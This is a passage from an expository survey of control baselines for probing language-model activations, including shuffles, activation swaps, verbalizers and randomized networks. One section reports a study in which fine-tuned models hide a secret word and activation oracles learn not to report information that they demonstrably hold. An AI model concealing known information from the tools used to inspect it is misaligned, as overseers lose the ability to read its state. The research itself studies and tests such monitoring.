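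Later studies have also used the term "control task" for ordinary shuffles. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) trained probes on the representations of two country names to predict whether the countries share a border. Accuracy was between 81% and 87%. The control permuted the labels across the whole dataset ten times and gave an accuracy of about 50%, so selectivity was 0.30 to 0.37. This permutation holds no surface feature fixed. A probe could score above the control by learning only that Russia has many neighbours and Iceland has none, without learning which countries border each other. The paper's selectivity is therefore not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's, although the formula is the same.

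### Does the control measure the probe or the network?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which turns the tagging task into text for GPT-2 to complete and trains only a sequence of vectors placed before that text. They ran all three on the trained network and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on real tags and then on one random tag per word.

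| Method | Trained GPT-2, real / random tags | Reset GPT-2, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 / 74.48 | 13.14 / 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 / 69.58 | 47.89 / 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 / 48.75 | 38.84 / 35.76 |

The two tests give opposite results for prompting. On the trained network, prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.80 points against 24.43 and 40.81 for the two probes, which suggests that it learns the most of the task by itself. On the reset network, prompting barely beat the 12.58% that comes from always choosing the most frequent tag, while the probes reached 39% and 48%, which suggests that it learns the least.

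All three methods also did worse on the random tags after the reset. If the probe alone determined control accuracy, resetting the network would not have changed it. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

This refutes the claim that only the probe can learn a control task, but most of the method still holds. Hewitt and Liang's account already requires the probe to identify the word from its activation vector, and their comparison of ELMo's layers relies on words being easier to identify in one layer than in another. Control accuracy depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily words can be identified from the activations. A difference between two probes on the same activations therefore reflects capacity, while a difference between two layers under the same probe reflects how easily the words can be identified. Prompting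 fits neither comparison well, because its trained vectors change the computation inside GPT-2 instead of reading saved activations.

Words can be easier to identify from an untrained network than from a trained one. In Hewitt and Liang's untrained recurrent network, a probe reached 96.3% on the real tags with a selectivity of 20.6, so its control accuracy was 75.7%, higher than in either trained layer. This result probably differs from Li and colleagues' because Hewitt and Liang's untrained network received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters.

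### Control functions and the information that context adds

A more basic objection concerns the purpose of probing. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define it as estimating the mutual information between activations and labels,

$$I(y; h) = \mathcal{H}(y) - \mathcal{H}(y \mid h),$$

where $\mathcal{H}(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $\mathcal{H}(y \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation vector. A probe's average loss is never below $\mathcal{H}(y \mid h)$ in expectation. Subtracting it from $\mathcal{H}(y)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. From this point of view, deliberately weakening a probe to make it selective only worsens the estimate. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the activations encode the structure"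 and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy.

They still want a baseline, and they get one by changing the activations instead of the labels. A control function $c$ removes information from the vector. Their main example identifies the word from its vector and replaces the vector with a fixed embedding of that word, which is the same in all sentences and so contains nothing about context. This is possible if no two contexts produce exactly the same vector, which they argue is a mild assumption. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

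$$\mathcal{G} = I(y; h) - I(y; c(h)) = \mathcal{H}(y \mid c(h)) - \mathcal{H}(y \mid h) = I(y; h \mid c(h)).$$

The last step holds because $c(h)$ is computed from $h$, so it adds no information once $h$ is known. The gain is zero exactly when activations and labels are independent given $c(h)$. If the control function $c(h)$ identifies the word, this independence is the null hypothesis of a shuffle within words. The shuffle tests whether context adds information about the label, and the gain estimates how much it adds.

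The labels in the table above are balanced overall, so $\mathcal{H}(y)$ is 1 bit. Once we know the position, the label probabilities are 80% and 20%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. If a probe gives each of its answers a probability of 90% and is right nine times out of ten, its average loss is 0.47 bits. The estimated gain over position is $0.72 - 0.47 = 0.25$ bits.

An estimated gain can mislead, because it comes from two imperfect probes. Each probe's expected loss exceeds the true conditional uncertainty by some error $\varepsilon$, so

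$$\hat{\mathcal{G}} = \mathcal{G} + \varepsilon_{\text{control}} - \varepsilon_{\text{real}}.$$

A poorly trained control probe makes the activations look more informative than they are. If the real probe is poorly trained, the estimated gain can fall below zero, even though the true gain is never negative.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, in eleven languages. For part-of-speech tags, BERT gave a higher estimate than the control in only five. They conclude that tagging depends mostly on the word itself and is not a very informative probing task. So a probe can reach a tagging accuracy like ELMo's 97.2% even if context contributes very little. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT gave higher estimates in all the languages, but at most 12% more information than the control.

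Pimentel and colleagues' objection to selectivity is harder to accept in full. Learning a task and extracting its answer are the same thing if data is unlimited and the probe is unrestricted. But activations never contain more information than the text, so a researcher interested only in the amount of information would have no reason to probe a network. They acknowledge this and call for a formal definition of ease of extraction, which control tasks are a rough attempt to measure.

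*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) replies to both sides. It recommends choosing probes by comparing them with a control, not by their loss on the real task alone. It also argues, from theory and experiments, that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent as long as the control is random. This makes the dispute smaller than it first appears, but only for random controls. Replacing each vector with a fixed embedding of its word preserves the word's relation to its real tags, while random tags destroy that relation, so we shouldn't expect the two baselines to give the same number.

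### Position in a chain of thought

A probe that reads many vectors from one long text may rely on their position in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) saved the activation vector at each token of the reasoning that language models wrote before answering a question. They then asked the same question again with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the activation vector at the end of that prompt with one of the saved vectors. They labeled the saved vector "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't, and used a linear probe to predict the label from the vector.

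The experiment covered 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On average, 17% of the vectors recovered the answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. Earlier work had found that vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating how far into the reasoning a token is.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls. The origin control is Hewitt and Liang's method with positions in place of words: all vectors at a given position receive the same random label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but randomises which questions recover. Mean AUROC over the 25 tasks was as follows, with 0.5 as chance:

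| Labels | Llama, layer 29 | Qwen, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The within-position scores show that position explains little of the result on average, though this varies by task. On multi-step arithmetic with Llama, the within-position control scored about 0.70 and the real probe scored 0.88. The real probe's margin over this control is 0.18, about half its 0.38 margin over chance. The real probe beat its within-position control in all 50 combinations of task and model. The weakest case was Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real probe scored 0.524, too close to chance to support any claim.

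The origin control scores higher than the within-position control because its labels depend entirely on position, which makes position much more informative than it really is. A probe that could identify every position exactly would have an AUROC of 1 on this control, so a score near 0.6 means the probe can tell positions apart only roughly. The within-position control is the better guide to the real result because it uses the success rates that actually occur.

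Two details may make the gap look larger than it should. The control probes used the regularization strength chosen for the real probes, which may not be the best setting for the shuffled labels. More importantly, a shuffle within positions mixes labels from different questions, so it doesn't hold question difficulty fixed. The training and test sets contained different questions, but a probe could still learn what easy questions have in common. A shuffle can't hold both question and position fixed, because each question has only one vector at each position. One could instead compute the AUROC separately within each question, or shuffle within a question among nearby positions.

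One experiment in the same study does hold the question fixed. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the recovering vectors and the failed vectors separately, then rotated the model's activation vector towards one of the averages before the model answered directly. In Llama, accuracy rose from 46% to 80% with the recovering average and fell to 9% with the failed one. Both averages came from the same chain of reasoning, so question difficulty can't explain the difference. But the vectors were labelled by whether inserting them led to a correct answer, so a large part of this effect follows from the labelling.

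The within-position control can also be applied to probes tested on a different task from the one they were trained on. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested probes this way, the mean AUROC was 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen, while the within-position control probes scored 0.518 and 0.507. Some of what the real probes learned therefore carries over between tasks, but the relation between position and success hardly does.

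### Moving whole series of labels

Neighbouring tokens in a text often have similar labels, and shuffling individual labels within a position destroys this similarity. *Refit the Probe* avoids this problem by exchanging whole label series, so every label keeps its neighbours as well as its position.

The study applied this to small models of several architectures that track a changing quantity through a sequence. In one task, the input is a string of brackets and the label at each token is the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10. Guessing uniformly among the eleven depths gives 9.1% accuracy, but guessing from position alone gives 24.2%, because depth changes by one at each token and all brackets must close by the end. A control that destroyed this pattern would have made the baseline about 15 points too low. Position helps little or not at all in the other two tasks. It gives 50.0% for tracking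 whether the number of ones in a binary string is odd or even, and 17.7% for tracking the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements, where guessing uniformly among the six possible orders gives 16.7%.

On all three tasks, the mean control scores stayed close to these position baselines at every layer, while the real probes reached at least 93.8%, so position doesn't explain the real probes' scores.

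This method needs sequences that line up position by position, which was easy here because all the training sequences had 40 tokens. Chains of reasoning vary in length, so exchanging their labels would require cutting them to a common length or matching chains of similar length.

Even a perfect position control can't rule out that a network solves the bracket task by counting tokens, because nesting depth equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. For a stricter test, the study had the probe predict the type of the innermost open bracket. This depends on order, since "([" and "[(" contain the same brackets but have different types innermost. A probe given only the counts still reached 75.5% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

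The study then held the counts fixed by selecting test examples instead of shuffling. It matched examples with the same counts of every token so far and the same last four tokens, but different answers. On this matched set, any classifier that uses only those features must score exactly 50%. A probe on the third of four layers scored 96.1% for transformers trained to predict the type of the innermost bracket, and 54.3% for those trained only to predict depth. Matching works where a shuffle would have too few examples to exchange, but it needs a dataset large or artificial enough to contain the matches.

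### Scrambling the coordinates of a vector

The shuffles described so far move whole vectors or their labels. A researcher can also scramble the numbers inside each vector, and the effect on a linear probe depends on how the scrambling differs between examples.

**One permutation for all examples.** If every vector's coordinates move in the same way, the probe can undo the scramble by moving its weights to match. Write the permutation as a matrix $P$, which satisfies $P^\top P = I$. Then

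$$(Pw)^\top (Ph) = w^\top P^\top P\, h = w^\top h, \qquad \lVert Pw \rVert = \lVert w \rVert.$$

If the activation dimensions are reordered in the same way for every example, reordering a probe's weights to match gives the same predictions and the same L2 penalty. Retraining therefore produces an equivalent probe with the same score, so an unchanged score after this shuffle is not evidence about what the activations encode. A frozen probe would fail, but only because its weights still refer to the old order.

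**A new permutation for each example.** Here the probe has no fixed rearrangement to learn. Each vector keeps its values, and therefore their average and its norm (its length), but the position of a value no longer means anything. A linear probe's score can still drop because the probe can no longer read the norm, even though the shuffle preserves it. Suppose every vector points in the same direction $u$, whose coordinates sum to zero, and the vectors of one class are twice as long as those of the other. A linear probe on the real vectors separates the classes perfectly by measuring the distance along $u$. After the shuffle, both classes have an average vector of zero.

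When the class averages are equal, a logistic probe has nothing to learn. At $w = 0$, it predicts the same probability $\pi$ for every example, where $\pi$ is the share of label 1, and the gradient of its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\pi - y)\,h] = \pi\left(\mathbb{E}[h] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid y = 1]\right) = 0.$$

The loss is convex, so zero weights are optimal and the probe falls to chance. This happens even though the scramble preserves the norm, which was the only difference between the classes. A better test for the norm is to rescale all vectors to the same length and retrain the probe, or to train a classifier on the norm alone.

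The second of Ojala and Garriga's two permutation tests shuffles each coordinate separately within each class; the first is the ordinary label shuffle. The researcher permutes the values of the first coordinate among the vectors labeled 1, does the same for every other coordinate with a new permutation each time, and then repeats the procedure for label 0. Each scrambled vector combines values from many examples in its class. Within each class, every coordinate keeps exactly the same distribution, but the coordinates no longer vary together.

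The scrambled data still contain information about the label, so the probe should stay above chance. In the dataset with "not", scrambling preserves the class averages, and a probe can detect the word as well as before. The test shows only whether the probe benefits from dependence between coordinates, so it can't rule out a surface feature.

A linear probe can benefit from dependence, as a simple model shows. Let both classes be equally common and normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their averages. The best linear classifier has accuracy

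$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Scrambling within classes leaves $\Delta$ alone and sets all the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ to zero, apart from chance fluctuations. The first two rows below follow from this formula with two coordinates of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class. The third row is a different case, in which neither coordinate predicts the label by itself.

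| How the coordinates relate to the label | Linear accuracy before | Linear accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The class averages differ by 1 in the first coordinate only | 87% | 69% |
| The class averages differ by 1 in both coordinates | 70% | 76% |
| The label is 1 when the two signs agree | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the second coordinate contains no signal but shares the first's noise. The probe subtracts it to cancel that noise, and scrambling makes this impossible. In the second row, the coordinates are near-copies, so the second adds little. Scrambling makes their noise independent, so they become two separate pieces of evidence and the task gets easier. Activation vectors often store the same information many times, so a higher score after scrambling is quite possible and doesn't mean that the coordinates were independent.

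In the third row, the label depends entirely on the relation between the coordinates, so a nonlinear probe could fall from 100% to 50% after the scramble. A linear probe is at chance both before and after, because the class averages are equal. We therefore can't conclude from an unchanged linear score that the activations lack dependence between coordinates that is relevant to the label.

Some evidence suggests that real probes use such dependence. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the cosine similarity between their probes' weights and the difference between the average recovering and failed vectors. It would be 1 for a probe that simply measured this difference, but the median was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. They explain that a probe may give weight to some coordinates only to cancel noise, as in the first row. Differences in scale between coordinates would also make the weights point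 in a different direction from the class difference. Scrambling within classes could separate the two explanations because it preserves scale.

The result also depends on the choice of axes. In the first row, we could describe each vector by the sum and difference of its two coordinates without losing any information. The sum and difference are uncorrelated, so scrambling them separately would leave the accuracy at 87%.

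## Swapping activations when the reader has other information

Some readers of activations are language models. They receive a written question along with the activations, and they also have knowledge from training, so they may answer correctly without using the activations. An ordinary probe can't do this because the activation vector is its only input.

To check whether the reader relies on the activations, a researcher can swap in another example's activations at test time while keeping the reader, the question and the correct answer the same. A frozen probe would then be right only by chance, but a language model can still get some answers from the question and its own knowledge. If the score hardly changes, the reader was not relying on the activations.

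Suppose the reader follows the activations on a share $\lambda$ of the questions and its own knowledge on the rest. It is correct with probability $a$ when it follows the right activations, $g$ when it uses its own knowledge, and $c$ when it follows another example's activations, since two examples can share an answer. If these probabilities don't depend on which questions fall into which share,

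$$A_{\text{real}} = \lambda a + (1-\lambda) g, \qquad A_{\text{swap}} = \lambda c + (1-\lambda) g, \qquad A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{swap}} = \lambda (a - c).$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, $a = 0.9$, $g = 0.6$ and $c = 0.01$, swapping the activations lowers accuracy from 87% to 7%. The reader would get 60% from its own knowledge alone, but the wrong activations mislead it. The 80-point drop therefore measures how much the reader relies on the activations, while the correct activations add only 27 points to its accuracy without them.

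The swap works best with open-ended questions. On yes/no questions $c$ is about 0.5, so a reader that follows the swapped activations scores the same as one that guesses. Counting how often the reader gives the donor's answer (the correct answer for the example that supplied the activations) can distinguish the two.

### Swapped token lists in the filler-token study

Language models sometimes answer better when meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, separates the question from the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) investigated what two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at the filler positions. For example, they asked "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and tried to recover the age, 35, from the activations at the dots.

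They used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation vector and gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They did this at every filler position in the second half of the layers. They then subtracted the average over examples, added up the scores and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens. A judge, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to name the number or thing the model was "thinking about". The judge saw the list and a general description of the task, but not the question or the model's answer.

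For the control, they gave the judge another example's list and scored its answer against the correct answer for the original example. The table shows accuracy in percent for DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, before and after the swap. Only the judge's first guess counts, except for the two atomic numbers, which both had to be among its top two guesses.

| Task for the model | What the judge had to recover | Haiku | Sonnet |
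|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a fact | The fact | 74.6 / 0.6 | 84.3 / 0.6 |
| Add two atomic numbers | Both numbers | 56.1 / 0.0 | 82.4 / 0.0 |
| Give a letter of an element's name | The element | 81.4 / 0.4 | 86.4 / 0.4 |
| Give a letter of a capital's name | The capital | 64.2 / 0.5 | 69.3 / 0.5 |

The two lists always came from the same model, the same task, and the same type and length of filler, so the swap preserved anything the judge could infer from the format or the usual range of answers. None of this was enough to answer correctly. Telling Haiku that the answer was a city raised its accuracy on capitals from 64.2% to 83.5% with the right lists, but Haiku got none right with swapped lists.

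Brauer and colleagues swapped the lists rather than the activations, but swapping the activations would have produced the same lists. The pipeline processes every example in the same way, and swapping examples doesn't change the average it subtracts.

The swap doesn't show whether the judge found the answer in the list or worked it out from other tokens there. Two further controls test this on the sums of atomic numbers. When Sonnet was given only the numbers in each list, its accuracy for DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3% to 36.4%, about the same as taking the two highest-ranked numbers without a judge. When Sonnet was given the full list with the two correct numbers replaced by random ones, its accuracy was still 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2.

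Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects answers from the listed candidates rather than generating them. The 39.2% is evidence against this in a large minority of cases. The correct numbers were no longer in those lists, so Sonnet probably derived them from the element names, which remained. One list they print has the Chinese word for boron in first place, from which Sonnet could derive the atomic number 5. The element names also appear in the question, so the filler positions may contain copies of them. A swap can't detect this copying because the names and numbers move together.

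Another of their tasks avoids the problem. The prompt defines variables with meaningless names, such as "bec" as 50 and "cad" as twice "bec" minus 21, and asks for a calculation using "cad". The network has to compute the intermediate value, here 79. That value was among the five highest-ranked numbers in 94.8% of examples without any judge, and in 1.3% after a swap. The starting value, which the prompt states, was among the top five in only 21.9%. The judges improved on the 94.8% by less than one point. This is good evidence that the network computed the value, but it comes from the task's design, not the swap.

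### Swapping the filler inside the model

The model that answers the question is also a reader with other information, because at the answer position it can attend to the question as well as the filler. Brauer and colleagues took the keys and values stored at the filler positions in one example (the donor) and inserted them into another, using 500 pairs of questions that asked for different facts plus the same number. With 100 dots as filler, DeepSeek V3 then gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases, and that answer's rank among possible next tokens improved from 96 to 11.

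On the task with variables, the transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs, but the new answer was the donor's in only 6.4%. Most of the changes therefore disrupted the calculation without transferring a result, which a drop in accuracy alone would not have shown.

The location of the transplant also mattered. For sums of two atomic numbers with 50 dots, replacing only the 12 positions where the logit lens had found the first number improved the donor answer's rank by 65 places. Replacing all 53 filler positions improved it by 70 places, and replacing only the other 41 improved it by 12.

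### Verbalizers that answer from their own knowledge

A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether such descriptions contain anything that we couldn't learn by prompting. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts a single activation vector into a model without training it further, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model to answer questions about all of a layer's activations.

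They began with six sets of questions from earlier evaluations, such as the currency of a country or the sport of an athlete. They also gave the same model the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, this input-only version had an average accuracy of 0.64, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes had 0.38. With Ministral-8B, the averages were 0.68 for the input-only version, 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't require activations. They may have helped LIT on Llama with athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and playing positions (0.66 against 0.59), where it was significantly better than the input-only version.

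Li and colleagues therefore built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 fictional people with six attributes each, including country and favourite food. They trained a target model on 500 biographies and interviews per person. They then gave it the text "My name is" followed by a name, and passed its activations to a verbalizer that had not been trained on the biographies. One version of the dataset has plausible attributes (for example, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan), another shuffles the attributes among the people, and a third invents both names and attributes.

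They also scored some of the answers against the labels of a different version. This test changes only the labels, not the activations. The table shows LIT's accuracy on the country question, using Llama.

| Facts taught to the target model | Labels used for scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Plausible | 0.72 |
| Plausible | Shuffled | 0.03 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.03 |
| Shuffled | Plausible | 0.94 |
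| Invented | Invented | 0.00 |

When the target model had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, the verbalizer still tended to answer Pakistan. Li and colleagues infer that the verbalizer used its own knowledge. The answer might also come from the target model, which could have associated the name with Pakistan before it learned the shuffled facts, and its activations may still reflect that association. In either case, the 0.72 in the first row is not evidence that the verbalizer read the facts taught to the target model.

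The zero for invented facts is harder to interpret because the facts may not have been present in the activations that the verbalizer received, even though the target model could recall 86% of the countries when prompted in words. On a larger set of invented people with at most ten values per attribute, a linear probe reached only 0.18 to 0.38.

In a better test of the verbalizers' own contribution, Li and colleagues taught them the invented facts and supplied activations from a Llama model that had never learned those facts. Depending on the attribute, LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. These scores were no lower overall than with a target model that knew the facts, where LIT scored 0.15 to 0.33 and Patchscopes 0.18 to 0.47.

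Li and colleagues say that a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero here, but lucky guesses can raise the score above that. Patchscopes produces one output per layer of the verbalizer and counts as correct if any of them contains the answer. Li and colleagues imitated this scoring on the shuffled version by prompting a model repeatedly without activations. The model scored 0.19 for both favourite sport and favourite board game, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

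More varied training may produce better readers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes/no classification and the prediction of neighbouring text. On their own version of PersonaQA with shuffled attributes, accuracy was about 5% for untrained models, about 14% for trained open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The verbalizers had not learned the shuffled facts. However, Karvonen and colleagues note that the verbalizers often answer even when their confidence is low, so some of the correct answers could be guesses, and swapping activations between people in the dataset would show how many.

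### Off-topic activations as a floor

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) used activations from unrelated prompts to estimate how much an activation oracle was guessing. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a word game with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave hints without saying the word, and others refused to reveal it. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B received a copy's activations and the question "What is the secret word in this text?". The oracle named the exact word 93% of the time when the activations came from copies giving hints.

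To set a floor, Bersia and Gaintseva used activations from the same copies while they answered questions such as "What is 15 times 27?". They argue that if the oracle still named the secret word, this would indicate bias or fabrication. For the copies trained to give hints, they applied the logit lens to a late layer of the oracle. The median rank of the secret word was between 1 and 3 with activations from hints, but between 1,411 and about 62,000 with activations from off-topic questions. The oracle was therefore not simply biased toward these words.

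However, a high off-topic score would have been ambiguous. From the off-topic activations, a linear probe identified which secret word a copy had, or that it had none, with at least 98% accuracy, where chance was 16.7%. Bersia and Gaintseva caution that the same copies appeared in the probe's training and test data, so it may have learned to distinguish individual copies instead of words. Still, fine-tuning left a trace in the activations even during arithmetic, and a good enough oracle might identify the word from that trace without guessing.

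Their main result shows that a low score can be misleading too. Oracles trained on the activations of a copy with a particular secret word became worse at naming that word. For copies trained only on the hinting game, the oracle trained on the original model recovered the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. Probes could still decode the word from inside these oracles, so the information had reached them, but they had learned not to report it.

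### Swapped, zeroed, noise and off-topic inputs

Each replacement for the right activations answers a slightly different question.

| Replacement | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Another example's activations | Realistic vectors from the same task | They point to a specific wrong answer, so the score can fall below what the reader knows |
| Zeros | No information about any example | The reader may never have met such an input |
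| Random noise | No information about any example | The vectors may not resemble any real activation |
| Off-topic activations | Realistic vectors that don't suggest a rival answer | They may still contain the information under test |

Replacing the activations with zeros or noise can underestimate what the reader can do alone. A language model may respond to unfamiliar vectors with nonsense or a refusal, even when it could have answered from its own knowledge. Its low score then makes the real activations look more useful than they are.

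The way in which Karvonen and colleagues insert activations makes the problem concrete. Their prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one they add the supplied vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling $v$ to the length of $h$:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

For $v = 0$ the fraction is $0/0$, which is undefined. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids the error but leaves $h' = h$, whereas in training the added vector always had the same length as $h$. When $v$ is noise, making it as long as a real activation doesn't make it more realistic, because multiplying $v$ by a positive number doesn't change the result. The noise still points in an unrealistic direction, since a random vector with 4,096 coordinates is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, including the average direction of real activations.

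Swapped activations avoid these problems because each vector is real, but the reader may still be unfamiliar with a question about one person paired with activations from a text about another. Using more than one replacement and reading the answers as well as scoring them is safest. If the reader still gives sensible but wrong answers, unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation for the low score. Prompting the reader with the question alone, without placeholders, gives an estimate of $g$ that doesn't depend on artificial vectors.

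### Input text inside the activations

A reader that passes all these controls may still only be recovering the input text, because swapping activations also swaps the information they carry about the text. The reader could reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from its own knowledge. It would then do well with the right activations and badly with swapped, zeroed, noise or off-topic ones, even though it used nothing from the target model except a copy of the input.

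Li and colleagues showed that this is feasible. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from the activations at layer 15 of Llama. Given the activations at all positions, it reproduced phrases such as "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" almost word for word. Given a single activation vector, it kept the general meaning but changed details such as the stadium, which became the Emirates. An ordinary Llama model given only the reconstructed text and the question scored 0.82 on currencies and 0.68 on the makers of products, against 0.79 and 0.67 for LIT with the real activations. It was less accurate than LIT on athletes' sports, at 0.76 against 0.84.

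We can separate the two explanations by holding the text fixed and changing the target model. Bersia and Gaintseva did this by making every copy of Qwen process the same request for a hint followed by the same neutral reply, such as "I understand." The oracle therefore could not use the text to tell which of the five secret words a copy had. The oracle trained on the original model still recovered the words well from the copies trained to give hints, which means it was using something that fine-tuning had added to the activations.

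## Baselines from the input text, the embedding layer and untrained networks

A probe can score well because the input text already contains the answer in a form the probe can use. Researchers measure how much of the score is possible without the trained network's computation by running the same kind of classifier on inputs that exclude it.

A **text-only baseline** is a classifier that receives features of the text and no activations. The simplest version is a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. TF-IDF weights these counts by rarity. In its basic form, item $v$ in text $x$ has the value

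$$\mathrm{count}(v, x) \cdot \log\frac{N}{N_v},$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $N_v$ is the number that contain $v$. A word that appears in every text gets $\log 1 = 0$. The items can also be short strings of characters, which lets the classifier use word endings.

A **layer-0 baseline** is a probe trained on $h_0$, the embeddings before the first attention module or MLP. An **untrained-network baseline** is a probe trained on the activations of a network with the same architecture but randomized weights. Researchers can randomize all the weights, or keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the layers above them. The second option preserves what the network learned in its embeddings.

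| Baseline | What the classifier can use |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | Which words occur |
| Layer 0 of the trained network | Which words occur, and what training stored about each one |
| Fully randomized network | Which words occur, and any mixture of them that random layers produce |
| Trained embeddings with randomized layers | What training stored about each word, and random mixtures of it |

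### Why an untrained transformer still carries word identity

An untrained network has one random embedding per token and uses it for every occurrence of that token, so a probe can learn which label goes with the embedding of "dogs".

Suppose each of $V$ words has an embedding $e_v$ made of $d$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Each embedding then has a length of about 1, and the dot product of two different embeddings is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so they are nearly perpendicular. Give every word an arbitrary label $y_v = \pm 1$ and choose the probe $w = \sum_v y_v e_v$. Its score for word $u$ is

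$$w^\top e_u = y_u \lVert e_u \rVert^2 + \sum_{v \neq u} y_v\, e_v^\top e_u .$$

The first term is close to the correct label, and the second is noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{(V-1)/d}$. For 100 words and 768 dimensions, the width of the smaller standard BERT model, the standard deviation is 0.36, so the probe gets about 99.7% of the words right. A fitted probe can match every label exactly when there are no more words than dimensions.

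The residual stream also carries word identity into later layers. Weights are usually small at initialisation, so attention scores are close to zero and each head attends almost equally to every position available to it. A random layer therefore adds a scrambled average of the surrounding text to each position, which leaves the original word readable along with traces of its neighbours.

An untrained network does not give related words similar embeddings. Its embedding of "puppy", for example, is no closer to "dog" than to "carburettor". The baseline can therefore be high when the test words also occur in the probe's training set, but the probe has little information about words it wasn't trained on.

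He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, designed their probes around this difference. They trained probes on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved training checkpoints, to detect whether the subject is plural in prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". Prompts that shared a noun always went into the same fold, so a probe couldn't memorise which nouns are plural. A probe that received only the prompt tokens stayed near chance, as did one that received random Gaussian features, which tests for overfitting much as a shuffle does. After 512 training steps, about 0.4% of the total, the probe on the network's activations was close to perfect, which word lookup can't explain. At that point the model itself still chose between "are" and "is" at chance.

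### A dead salmon and 100 randomized networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers showed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper looks for the equivalent in language models by running a complete analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism being sought. A simple probe for positive or negative sentiment still scored above chance on a BERT with entirely random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews.

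Correcting for multiple tests would not fix the problem with that probe, because the words do predict the sentiment. The paper therefore compares the trained network with 100 randomized copies. It computes the permutation p-value as before, but takes the null scores from probes on the randomized copies.

**Sentiment.** The paper averaged BERT's activation vectors over each of 1,000 review sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. All layers of the trained network clearly beat random guessing, but none differed significantly from the randomized networks. Words such as "awful" and "superb" reveal much of a sentence's sentiment, and a probe can still detect them after the vectors are averaged, so this result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. The trained network's advantage over the random ones grew in later layers, and a larger dataset might have produced a significant difference.

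**Parts of speech.** On 500 sentences, the accuracy of part-of-speech probes peaked in BERT's middle layers. Only those layers beat the randomized networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always chooses the most frequent tag. The paper warns that the other layers may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, because much of it is already available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. When a layer doesn't beat the randomized networks, the test can't attribute its information about a property to training. The paper therefore recommends reporting how much the trained network adds to the random baseline.

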